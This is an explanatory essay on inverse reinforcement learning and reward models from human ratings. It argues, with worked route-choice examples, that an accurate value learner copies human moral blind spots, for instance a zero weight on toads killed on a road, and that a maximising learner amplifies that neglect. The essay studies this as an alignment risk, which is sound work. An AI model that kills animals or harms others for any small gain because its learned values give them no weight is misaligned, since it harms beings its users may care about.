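# How accurate inverse reinforcement learning inherits human moral blind spots

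## How a machine infers values from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as a rule that scores outcomes, and trains a machine by trial and error to score well. IRL instead looks for the scoring rule that best explains observed behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write the rule down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and a related, older approach in economics, contrasts chess, which has an obvious score (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have none.

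Some researchers want to use the same methods to teach AI systems human values in general. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls IRL the primary paradigm of value learning for AI. But whole societies have given no weight to some beings and some harms, mostly without noticing, and even a learner that explains their conduct correctly would seem bound to infer that those beings and harms do not matter. Whether that follows depends on how the inference works.

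### A drive to work

Take a woman who drives to work every morning. At any moment she is on some stretch of road, which is the *state*. At each junction she picks a turn, which is the *action*. Her *policy* is the rule that describes her habits: for every stretch of road, how likely she is to take each turn. The *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much she wants it, and the reward of a whole trip is the sum of the numbers along the way. (In longer problems, later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones.)

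Nobody could fill in such a number separately for every stretch of road in a city, so most work on IRL describes outcomes by their *features*, meaning measurable aspects such as minutes spent or litres burnt. Each feature gets a *weight*, the amount that one unit of it adds to or takes from the reward:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a driver choosing between two routes, each scored on time and fuel. The scores are negative because less of each is better. The city route scores −1.8 on time and −2.0 on fuel, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives time a weight of 2 and fuel a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so she takes the highway, even though it is slower and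 she gives time more weight. If she gives fuel a weight of 0 instead, the totals are −3.6 and −4.2, so she takes the city route.

### Running the problem backwards

An observer has to infer her weights from her trips alone. If she takes the highway, the observer learns only that her fuel weight is more than three-eighths of her time weight (the point at which the two routes tie). Very many pairs of weights meet that condition.

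In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out this problem in general form. They characterized the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It even includes the function that assigns zero to every outcome, because any behaviour is optimal under it. To choose among these functions, they proposed a heuristic of preferring the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives.

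Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought only a policy that does about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and used driving as their example. Their algorithm matches the machine's behavior to the expert's so that their trips contain, on average, as much of each feature. Both then earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The machine can therefore end up driving like the expert without anyone having recovered what the expert wants.

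Many policies can match the same observed features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose among them with a principle from statistics, taking the probability distribution over routes that matches the observed features and assumes as little as possible beyond that. The probability of a route then increases exponentially with its reward. The method adjusts the reward weights until the predicted routes contain as much of each feature as the drivers' real routes do.

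They tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Many current methods still use the maximum-entropy principle, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). Models and datasets have also grown much larger. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips, which improved route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

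### The noisy-choice rule

Real people don't take their best route every day. The exponential rule allows for this, and it comes in a form that covers any choice among options:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{b} e^{R(b)/\sigma}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, the sum runs over all the options open to the person, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices are. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero the person always takes the best option; as it grows, the choices approach pure chance. Where a choice has later consequences, $R(a)$ stands for the reward of the option plus what the person can expect to gain afterwards. With only two options the rule reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their rewards:

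$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a)-R(b))/\sigma}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, weights of 2 and 1 put the highway ahead by 0.2, and the commuter takes it on about 55% of mornings. Weights of 2 and 0 put it behind by 0.6, and she takes it on about 35%. Frequencies therefore carry more information than a single best choice, because they show by how much one option beats another.

But a highway share of 55% also fits a driver with a time weight of 0 and a fuel weight of 0.25, who does not mind long journeys. To tell the two drivers apart, the observer needs a choice with a different trade-off, such as one between two routes that take equally long, where one scores a full unit better on fuel. A driver with a fuel weight of 1 takes the more fuel-efficient route 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.25 takes it 56% of the time. A driver with a fuel weight of 0 splits her trips evenly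 between the two. A zero weight therefore appears in the data as choices that stay the same when only that feature varies.

Economists had this formula decades earlier, from work by McFadden in 1973 and Rust in 1987, but they interpreted the noise differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic models people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything they see. In IRL the randomness is usually part of the behaviour itself, though the formula gives the same numbers under both interpretations.

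A *planner* is any such account of how a person turns values and beliefs into choices, including the effects of noise, ignorance and bias. The exponential rule is one planner among many, and using the wrong one leads to wrong conclusions about the person's values. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the planner doesn't allow for misreading, the machine will infer that he likes anchovies. A theorem about values and errors shows that behaviour alone cannot establish which planner is right.

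### From routes to ratings

Chatbot developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show annotators, people they pay or ask to judge a system's outputs, two replies to the same request and record which one the annotator prefers. They then fit a reward function to the preferences and train the system to score well on it. According to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), RLHF shares IRL's aim of learning desired behaviour from human input but uses preferences instead of demonstrations.

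The arithmetic is the same too. The usual rule for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train a neural network on human comparisons. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write it, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

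which is the two-option rule from the commuter's case with $\sigma$ set to 1. An annotator choosing between two replies and a driver choosing between two roads pose the same estimation problem. Suppose annotators compare dinner menus that a chatbot has written, and their choices turn on taste, cost and clarity but never on how many animals a menu requires. The best-fitting reward function will then ignore the number of animals. A reward model built from a neural network has no list of weights in which to look up the zero, but it has the equivalent: change the number of animals, hold the rest of the menu fixed, and the score stays where it was.

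So an argument about what IRL learns from people's conduct also applies to systems trained on ratings, with one reservation. People may rate responses by a standard they don't follow when it would require them to give something up. Someone who eats chicken every day might still prefer the reply that mentions the chickens' welfare, and the two kinds of data would then yield different weights for the same person.

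### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some changes to the reward function don't affect the choices it predicts. Adding 10 to the reward of every route leaves the differences between routes the same, so the choice probabilities don't change. Multiplying both the rewards and $\sigma$ by 3 doesn't change them either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons. Given enough precise comparisons, the learned reward of each trip differs from the true one only by a constant, and neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a positive number changes which trips rank higher.

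(The constant has to go on the whole trip. Adding it to every stretch of road would penalize or favour routes made of many short stretches, and Ziebart and colleagues did find a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per stretch in their taxi data.)

Neither operation can hide a neglected feature. Adding a constant doesn't change the weights, and multiplying by 3 turns weights of 2 and 1 into 6 and 3 but leaves a weight of 0 unchanged.

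### What makes a learner accurate

From here on, an *accurate learner* is one whose reward model can express the values of the *demonstrators* (the people whose behaviour it observes), whose planner is correct, and whose data determine the weights, apart from the harmless ambiguities.

Researchers have studied how each of these demanding conditions can fail. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how robust the inference is when the planner, the model of how preferences relate to behaviour, is wrong. They derived conditions that identify which kinds of error matter under each standard model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier work that improved the inference by modelling people's uncertainty or by learning how they fall short of their own goals.

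Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues provide the most useful data here because they simulated the agents and so knew the true weights each agent gave its values. In one simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise weighs professionalism (sound practice, which includes not throwing away one's own life) against proximity (saving as many people as possible at all costs). The algorithm recovered the weights almost exactly. When an agent gave one value a weight of 0, the algorithm estimated it at 0.002 or less.

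In the other simulation, agents chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to fuel, comfort and time. One agent gave fuel a weight of 0, but the algorithm estimated 0.148. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on the same roads, so different mixtures of the two explain the same trips. The wrong weights still predicted the agent's preference between randomly chosen pairs of routes 95% of the time, so good prediction does not guarantee correct weights. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the algorithm worked from the agents' complete policies, while a real learner would have only a sample of trips. The team had not yet tested the method on real sequences of human decisions.

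Data can also fall short when a person never has occasion to act on a value. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one, so his behaviour leaves the weight on that value undetermined. A fitting procedure may still set the weight to zero (the one that Ziebart and colleagues used tends to shrink weights), but that zero is not evidence about what he cares about. An accurate learner, by definition, does not give zero weight to something he values.

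### A missing feature and a zero weight

One reason a learned reward function can leave out a harm is that the model has no feature for it. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but they described each route only by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Their model would represent a driver who avoids a street because children play there as someone who mildly dislikes local roads. Such a learner is inaccurate because its reward model cannot capture what the driver values. This technical problem can be fixed by adding a feature for children near the road and refitting the model, which would then give the driver's concern a weight.

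A model may also include a feature and correctly give it a weight of zero. Suppose the road data list how many hedgehogs die on each stretch of road, and the drivers know these numbers but ignore them when choosing routes. An accurate learner then gives hedgehogs a weight of zero, and fitting the model on ten times as many trips or using a larger network gives the same result. The argument about inherited blind spots concerns only this case, in which the zero accurately describes the drivers and an engineer would find no fault to repair.

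## What counts as a moral blind spot

Route data can show that drivers give hedgehogs a weight of zero, but not whether this is a moral failing, which depends on whether hedgehog deaths matter.

A *moral blind spot* is a morally relevant being or harm that a group gives little or no weight in its conduct, mostly without noticing. Ignoring the colour of lampposts is not a moral blind spot, because their colour doesn't matter morally. The neglect must show in what people do, whatever they say, and it must be common in the group, so one callous person among considerate ones is not enough. People may see the neglected being every day, as slave owners did, and still not notice that they are leaving out something important.

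The definition covers harms as well as beings because a society can care about one of a person's interests and overlook another. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, give the example of the *Titanic*. Women and children went first into the lifeboats when it sank in 1912, but American women had no general right to vote at the time.

### Slips, weakness of will and open disagreement

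A driver who wants to spare hedgehogs may still take the wrong turn one evening. Over many trips she will use the hedgehog roads less than other people do, so she gives hedgehogs some weight. A person with a blind spot makes the same choices whatever happens to the neglected being. A single lapse doesn't show whether someone made a mistake or has a blind spot. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (Mason and Wilson, 2017) discusses the philosopher Angela Smith's example of a woman who forgets a friend's birthday because she doesn't care enough about the friend. Forgetting one birthday could be noise, but forgetting ten in a row probably isn't.

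Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement, as when someone who thinks it wrong to buy eggs from caged hens buys them anyway and feels bad about it. Someone with a moral blind spot about the hens does not judge the purchase wrong. The two may buy exactly the same things, in which case their purchases alone do not show which of them has the blind spot.

In an open disagreement, such as the one over abortion, both sides give reasons, so neither has overlooked the issue, though one may be badly wrong. The boundary between open disagreements and blind spots is blurry, because most practices that people now condemn had critics at the time. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in a newspaper article that Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?* quotes, lists three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against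 it; its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments; and its supporters avoid truths that might force them to face what they are part of. On this account, a blind spot can persist after people have heard the arguments against it, so long as most of them carry on without answering. Appiah thinks industrial meat is such a case. He observes, in a passage that the blog Kavvanah (2010) reproduces, that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely offer a moral justification, although Jeremy Bentham was already asking in the 18th century whether animals can suffer.

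### Three cases

Slavery in antiquity fits the definition, with some exceptions. According to a summary of Bernard Williams's *Shame and Necessity* on the blog Philobiblon, in *A moral test*, the classical Greeks did not generally try to justify slavery. They believed that their society could not function without it, hoped that it would never happen to them or their relatives, and otherwise ignored the problem. So they knew that enslavement was bad for the slave. Aristotle examined the ethics of slavery and defended some of it as natural. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, attacked slavery in a sermon more fiercely than any other surviving ancient text does, according to *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), but he did not call for abolition there, as Huffmaster (2019) points out. The word "mostly" in the definition allows for a few people like these.

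Shoppers choosing farmed salmon compare price and freshness but hardly ever ask how the fish lived or died. It is less clear whether fish matter morally, which depends on whether they can suffer and how much their suffering counts. Even slight moral weight could add up across many animals. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) considers what follows if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Killing the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year would then be as wrong as killing a million people. Farms around the world kill far more fish than pigs, so a still smaller fraction would give the same total. Neglecting farmed fish is therefore a moral blind spot if they matter even slightly, but not if they don't matter at all.

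Harms to people not yet born are too varied to count as a single blind spot. Many people know that climate change will hurt their descendants. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), observes that few of them know how to change a society's behaviour enough to avert the worst of it, which is more a problem of inertia than of blindness. Other harms attract less attention. Williams describes American towns that residents can get around only by car, and that later generations would have to rebuild almost entirely if they had to give up private cars. The towns' planners probably gave little thought to this.

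### Four sources of neglect

People can neglect the same being for quite different reasons.

1. Ignorance: they lack a relevant fact. In an example from Mason and Wilson, Brian pours poison into his partner's tea because he thinks it is milk. He may wish his partner nothing but good.
2. Inattention: they know the fact, but it doesn't come to mind when they choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes beliefs that a person is consciously thinking from beliefs that would surface only under certain conditions. A shopper may be able to describe a salmon farm if someone asks, and never think of it at the fish counter.
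3. Indifference: they know the fact, have it in mind and care little. The drivers who have the hedgehog figures in front of them and ignore them belong here.
4. Avoidance: they don't know, or don't think about it, because that would cost them something. Mason and Wilson imagine a tabloid editor who demands gossip about a celebrity and takes care never to ask how her reporters get it.

Information can correct ignorance, as a reminder can correct inattention. Neither does much about indifference, and people who are avoiding the information will tend to avoid reminders too.

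Real cases are harder to sort. Mason and Wilson describe an American father in 1952 who pays for his sons' education but not his daughter's. He loves her and wants only good for her, but he is mistaken about her capabilities and rights. His mistake about her capabilities is ignorance, but his mistake about her rights is hard to classify because, as Mason and Wilson admit, the line between factual and moral mistakes is hard to draw. Buyers of slave-grown sugar and cotton, in the Appiah passage that Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* quotes, "simply didn't think about what made those goods possible". Appiah calls this strategic, but some of them may never have had occasion to think about it. Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, argues that much motivated ignorance is not willful, and defines it as a self-protective lack of knowledge that spares members of a dominant group from reflecting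 on their privileges.

Philosophers disagree about why the ancient Greeks failed to see that slavery was wrong. Michele Moody-Adams argues that they avoided the question because they benefited from slavery, choosing not to know something important that would otherwise have been easy to know. Benson (2001), in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that it was not easy to know, since Aristotle had every incentive to leave the question alone, yet looked into it and still got it wrong. Aristocrats who never worked beside slaves also saw little of what slaves could do. For a slave brought up to think of himself as someone's equipment, Benson finds inability far more plausible than avoidance. In Aristotle's case, he claims only that inability is at least as probable as self-interest.

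Most of this literature is about blame. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) describes Gideon Rosen's view that all blame goes back to some act that the person knew at the time to be wrong, and argues that many ordinary wrongdoers are blameworthy without any such act. The definition used here doesn't depend on whether the person is to blame, because a machine that observes how the father of 1952 spends his money records the same payments either way.

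### How far concern extends

Psychologists call the set of beings a person cares about their *moral circle*, with those who matter most at the centre. Marshall and colleagues report that adults across cultures care mostly about friends and family, and less about outsiders and animals. Adults also feel less concern for animals more distantly related to humans, such as fish.

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that moral concern has widened over history, from family and tribe to nation and race, and that reason drives the expansion. Many psychologists have assumed that children's moral concern widens in the same way as they grow up. Marshall and colleagues review evidence that on some questions it narrows instead. In one experiment, American adults and children aged five to nine chose between saving people and saving animals. The children tended to save two dogs, or ten pigs, over one person.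 The adults saved one person over even a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. Later studies found the same pattern in Poland and Spain. In another experiment, adults were more inclined than children to ignore information about an animal's intelligence when people usually eat that animal, such as a chicken. This looks like avoidance, or at least a habit of disregarding such facts.

Concern for strangers also narrowed with age, but only in some places. Younger children in five countries said that a bystander has to help a child in need, even a stranger's child. Older children in Germany and the United States said only parents have this duty. Older children in India and Japan mostly still said that bystanders have to help, and those in Uganda held this view more strongly than the younger ones did.

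These are answers to hypothetical questions, most of them from Western children. Findings on actual behaviour are mixed, and some studies show older children giving more to strangers. If children learn from adults that some animals are food, adults' low concern for those animals is partly a product of upbringing. But older children may have understood that helping one individual uses up resources that could help another, in which case some of the narrowing reflects better knowledge. None of this conflicts with Singer's claim about history, since each generation's moral circle could narrow as it grows up and still end up wider than its parents' circle.

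### Williams's argument

People have already pointed out the neglect of slaves, fish and future generations. Williams argues that, whatever one thinks of these cases, there is probably another that no one has pointed out. He calls wrongdoing a *moral catastrophe* when it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. In the case of slavery, that includes people who merely bought what slaves produced.

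His inductive argument is that nearly every past society practised some grave wrong, and many of the people involved sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. We are equally confident and have no better way of seeing our own mistakes, so we are probably making some too.

If Moody-Adams is right, fewer people in past societies did wrong unknowingly than we might think, and more suppressed what they half knew. Williams can't believe that so many people who spoke of justice and honour were pretending, but he says that he is not a historian and that this is largely his own impression. Moody-Adams's objection weakens his claim that they were sincere more than the claim that neglect is common, because avoiding what they half know also leads people to give victims no weight.

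One can also doubt that we still make moral mistakes like those of the past. According to the Philosophical Disquisitions post, it is arrogant to think that we have reached a final understanding of morality. But the objection only requires that our remaining mistakes be less serious than slavery. Williams answers that a generation free of moral error would probably follow one that was almost free of it, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. This is a good reason to expect that we still make moral mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect catastrophic ones.

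The disjunctive argument doesn't depend on history. A society can be wrong about who matters, what harms them, how severely to punish, how much to give to the poor, how much it owes to its successors, and so on. Suppose there are 15 independent ways of being catastrophically wrong, and we are 95% confident of having avoided each one. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

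Williams considers these numbers conservative, but they are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At 99% confidence in each item, the total falls to 14%, and it takes about 70 items to bring it back above 50%. The result also depends on the items being independent. Doubt that any moral truths exist would apply to every item at once, though it lowers the total less than one might expect. If a person gives a 40% chance that there is no moral truth, and still gives each of the 15 mistakes a 5% chance overall, the probability of at least one mistake is about 44%.

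Even so, 54% is not the probability of a blind spot as defined here. Many items on Williams's list, such as abortion, prisons and taxes, are matters of open disagreement. Others involve giving something too much weight. For example, he suggests that if fetuses don't matter morally, a culture that teaches women to continue unwanted pregnancies is disrupting their lives for no good reason. He does allow for mistakes that nobody has discussed, such as failing to help a second, subordinate consciousness that might exist in each human brain. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the probability of such mistakes.

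Williams thinks that a society cannot avoid moral mistakes just by being cautious, because it can err in opposite directions. He recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that are easy to change. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. Had the states ratified it, the amendment would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. The Philosophical Disquisitions post objects that if uncertainty is this wide, Williams's remedies are risky too, because moral revolutionaries have led societies into disaster and constitutions that are hard to amend offer some protection against them.

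### What makes neglect an error

All of this assumes that a weight can be *wrong*, and there are two ways to understand that.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On their view, giving fish no weight is a mistake if fish matter, even if everyone would approve of it after a lifetime of reflection. Williams, who writes mainly for realists, argues that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world still lived a morally terrible life. Realists have to explain why so many intelligent people in the past missed the truth, and why the same thing isn't misleading realists now.

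The alternative is to judge people by their own deeper standards. The father of 1952 wants his daughter to flourish, so he is making a mistake by his own standards if she could have thrived at university. People needn't be able to state these standards. Mason and Wilson cite Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck helps Jim escape slavery because he senses that Jim is a person, although he has never consciously rejected the racist views around him. Aristotle is a harder case, because he did reflect and still approved of some slavery. To count this as a mistake by his own standards, one would have to show that better evidence about slaves would have changed his mind.

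The choice between these views matters most for indifference. Ignorance, inattention and avoidance usually keep people from acting on something they already care about, so their own standards can condemn the result. But suppose someone knows how farmed fish die, thinks about it and doesn't care. If he also believes that suffering is bad whoever suffers, he contradicts himself. If he believes nothing of the kind, only a realist can say that he is mistaken. (Whether reflection would bring different people to the same standards is a separate question, which matters for proposals to idealize their values.)

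A sceptic denies that any moral standard exists beyond the values people have now. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that claims of moral progress require moral standards by which to judge it, and that moral nihilists believe there are none. On this view, abolition replaced one set of values with another without correcting a mistake. A learner that gives fish zero weight because its demonstrators do would be accurate, and could not be wrong in any other sense. It would have inherited values that some other people dislike, but not a blind spot.

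The sceptic's conclusion depends on the premise that only the weights visible in people's conduct count as their values. Many people also want to know the relevant facts, want to be consistent, and don't want their grandchildren to think of them as we think of slave owners. If present values are the only standard, these count too, and they are enough to make much ignorance, inattention and avoidance a mistake by people's own standards. A designer who treats a learned reward function as a complete account of what people value makes the same assumption as the sceptic, usually without arguing for it. The sceptic's conclusion does hold for indifference that conflicts with nothing else a person believes, unless moral realism is true. If it isn't, someone who cares about fish can oppose the zero weight a machine has learned to give them, but can't call it an error.

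## Why an accurate learner reproduces the neglect

Let X be any being or harm that a group of people neglects. A machine that learns values from the group's behavior will learn to give X zero weight, whether or not that can justifiably be called an error.

1. The demonstrators' conduct gives X no weight.
2. An accurate learner recovers the weights behind the demonstrators' conduct.
3. The learner chooses whatever scores best on the reward function it has recovered.
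4. So the learner acts as if X did not matter.

This requires no malicious designer. Whether a group's conduct really gives some X no weight is a question about that group, and farmed fish are a fair candidate today. That an accurate learner recovers the weights follows from the definition of an accurate learner, so in practice the question is how close a real system comes to being one. That the learner then picks whatever scores best is its designers' decision. (Some designers would rather build a machine that serves people than one that takes over their goals, though a machine that serves people who neglect X may treat X no better.)

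A learner that gives X zero weight has no goal of harming X, but it will harm X for any gain, however small.

Scheutz and others raised a version of this worry in 2017, objecting that IRL may pick up the unethical biases in its training data. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports the objection and defends its own method, which also learns from human data. The paper argues that the data needn't be perfect, because most people obey a universal ethical code and the pooled data will therefore reveal it. This argument works for wrongs that only a minority commits, such as theft, but not for a blind spot, where the pooled data mostly shows people committing the wrong. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the more general point that a machine that imitates people copies conduct that "may or may not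 rise to the level of correct ethical behavior".

### A road with toads on it

Two roads lead from a village to a town. One is two minutes shorter, but it crosses the path that toads take to their pond, and each trip along it kills two of them. The other road kills none. The drivers know all this. Their reward for a trip is

$$R = -m - w\,t$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes, $t$ the number of toads killed, and $w$ the weight of one dead toad, measured in minutes. A driver with a $w$ of 3 would spend up to three minutes to spare one toad. If the noise scale $\sigma$ is one minute, the noisy-choice rule gives the share of trips on the toad road as

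$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - 2w)}}$$

The learner first needs the noise scale, which it can estimate from other roads in the district. When neither of two roads has toads and one is two minutes shorter, drivers take the shorter one 88.1% of the time. The rule predicts this rate if the noise scale is one minute, since $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is 0.881.

On the road with toads, the drivers also take the shorter route 88.1% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2, so $2 - 2w = 2$ and $w = 0$. Even a slight concern would have changed the figure. If a dead toad bothered the drivers as much as six extra seconds on the road ($w = 0.1$), the share would have been 85.8%. (Drivers who had never heard of the toads would also produce 88.1%. Telling them apart from drivers who know and don't care is a separate and difficult problem.)

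More data only narrows the estimate of $w$ around zero. After 1,000 trips on this choice, the 95% margin is about 0.10 on either side of zero, and after 100,000 trips it is about 0.01. Testing the model on held-out trips wouldn't reveal the neglect either, because a weight of zero predicts those trips as well as any model could.

Ratings can pass on distortions in the same way, including those that give something too much weight. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), human raters judged how an automated vehicle behaved in moral dilemmas. They rewarded what looked like heroism, and the trained agent learned self-sacrificing behaviour that the study's utilitarian standard did not support. On the paper's interpretation, the agent had learned ethics as people practise it. But the reward model had also overfitted noise in the ratings, so it was not an accurate learner in the sense used here,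 and some of the result may be fitting error.

### What maximizing does to a weight

The drivers are noisy, and on 119 of every 1,000 trips they take the slower road for no particular reason. The learner computes that the toad road is two units better and takes it every time, so it kills 2,000 toads per 1,000 trips, compared with the drivers' 1,762. The drivers' lapses had spared 238 toads by accident and added 238 minutes of driving.

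The effect depends on the weight. The table gives the number of toads killed per 1,000 trips if the drivers had cared more.

| Weight of one dead toad (minutes) | Drivers on the toad road | Drivers' toll | Learner's toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 1,762 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 1,462 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 26.9% | 538 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 36 | 0 |

With a weight of 3, each trip on the toad road would be four units worse than the alternative (two minutes gained, six minutes' worth of toads lost). The learner would never take the toad road, so it would spare more toads than drivers who care about them but sometimes take it by mistake. Maximizing therefore amplifies concern as readily as neglect, but it doesn't preserve anything in between. Drivers with a weight of 0.5 care a little, and their trips reflect it, but on this road their learner behaves exactly like one that gives toads no weight.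 The two learners would choose differently only on roads with more toads or smaller time savings.

Designers could avoid the amplification by having the machine choose roads in the same proportions as the drivers, but they often have practical reasons not to. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google deploys the route model discussed earlier. Its engineers compute a reward for every road segment in advance, store the results, and run a fast search for the route with the highest total. Sampling a route from the drivers' predicted choices would require evaluating the learned policy at every step of every request, which the engineers think takes too much computation for many online services. Under the maximum-entropy model, the highest-reward route is also the most likely one, so everyone who asks gets the route that drivers take most often.

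That model's features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type, but not animals. The largest version also learns a separate reward for each road segment, which can account for things the features miss. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment from their trips, which cancelled the error. If drivers avoided a road because toads cross it, the model could similarly learn a penalty for that segment without any data on toads. It can't learn that penalty from drivers who ignore the toads.

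Google collected the training trips while people were using navigation. If most drivers follow the recommended route, later trips will contain fewer lapses, both on roads with toads and on roads without. A model refitted to those trips would still give toads a weight of zero, and the drivers' disregard for toads would look more deliberate than it was.

### Choices that no driver has faced

A machine could learn to drive as people do on known roads by copying their turns, but a learned reward function also covers new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) learned a reward function from recordings of people playing a cooking game in one kitchen layout, where they could help another player or get on with their own soup.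 The paper then applied that function to six new layouts with no further training.

A zero transfers too. Suppose a new road opens that saves one second and kills 1,000 toads on every trip. One second is a sixtieth of a minute, so the new road is better by 0.017 units, and the learner takes it every time. (Drivers with exactly the same reward function would take it 50.4% of the time, because the noise swamps so small a difference.)

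No driver has ever faced that choice, and real drivers may well not go along with it. Someone who ignores two toads might well turn round at the sight of a thousand. If so, the drivers' concern is close to zero for small numbers of toads and rises steeply for large ones. A learner that multiplies a constant $w$ by the number of toads can't express this, so it isn't an accurate learner. Its neglect of the thousand toads is inherited only if the drivers would be indifferent to that many too.

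After 100,000 trips on the toad road, the margin of error on $w$ is 0.01, so the drivers might still be willing to give up ten minutes to spare 1,000 toads. For 1,000 dead toads to weigh less than one second, $w$ must be below 1/60,000. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so it would take something like 30 billion trips to establish that. A cautious designer could have the machine avoid the new road, or ask someone, until it has better evidence. A system that acts on its best estimate ignores the uncertainty, so in practice a real learner in the extreme case might treat the toads worse than its evidence about the drivers supports.

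### Outperforming the demonstrators

Machines sometimes surpass the people they learn from. If a learner can drive better than its demonstrators, perhaps it can also be morally better.

Abbeel and Ng's method can't do either, because it matches the expert's average features. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that its guarantee means the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". On the toad road, an apprentice that matches the drivers takes as long as they do and kills as many toads, 1,762 per 1,000 trips. This at least avoids the amplification, provided that dead toads are a listed feature. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert lapses when the true cost lies outside the family of costs considered.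 An apprentice whose feature list omits toads could match the drivers on every listed feature and kill any number of toads.

Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by setting up a game. The apprentice picks a policy $\psi$, and an opponent then picks the feature weights $w$ that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert. The apprentice's best result is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\;\left[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\right]$$

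where $\mu(\psi)$ is the average amount of each feature that the apprentice collects and $\mu_E$ is the expert's. The weights must all be zero or positive, which means that someone has to tell the algorithm beforehand whether each feature is good or bad. The value $v^*$ is never negative, since the apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert. If some policy collects more of every good thing than the expert does, $v^*$ is positive, and the apprentice beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

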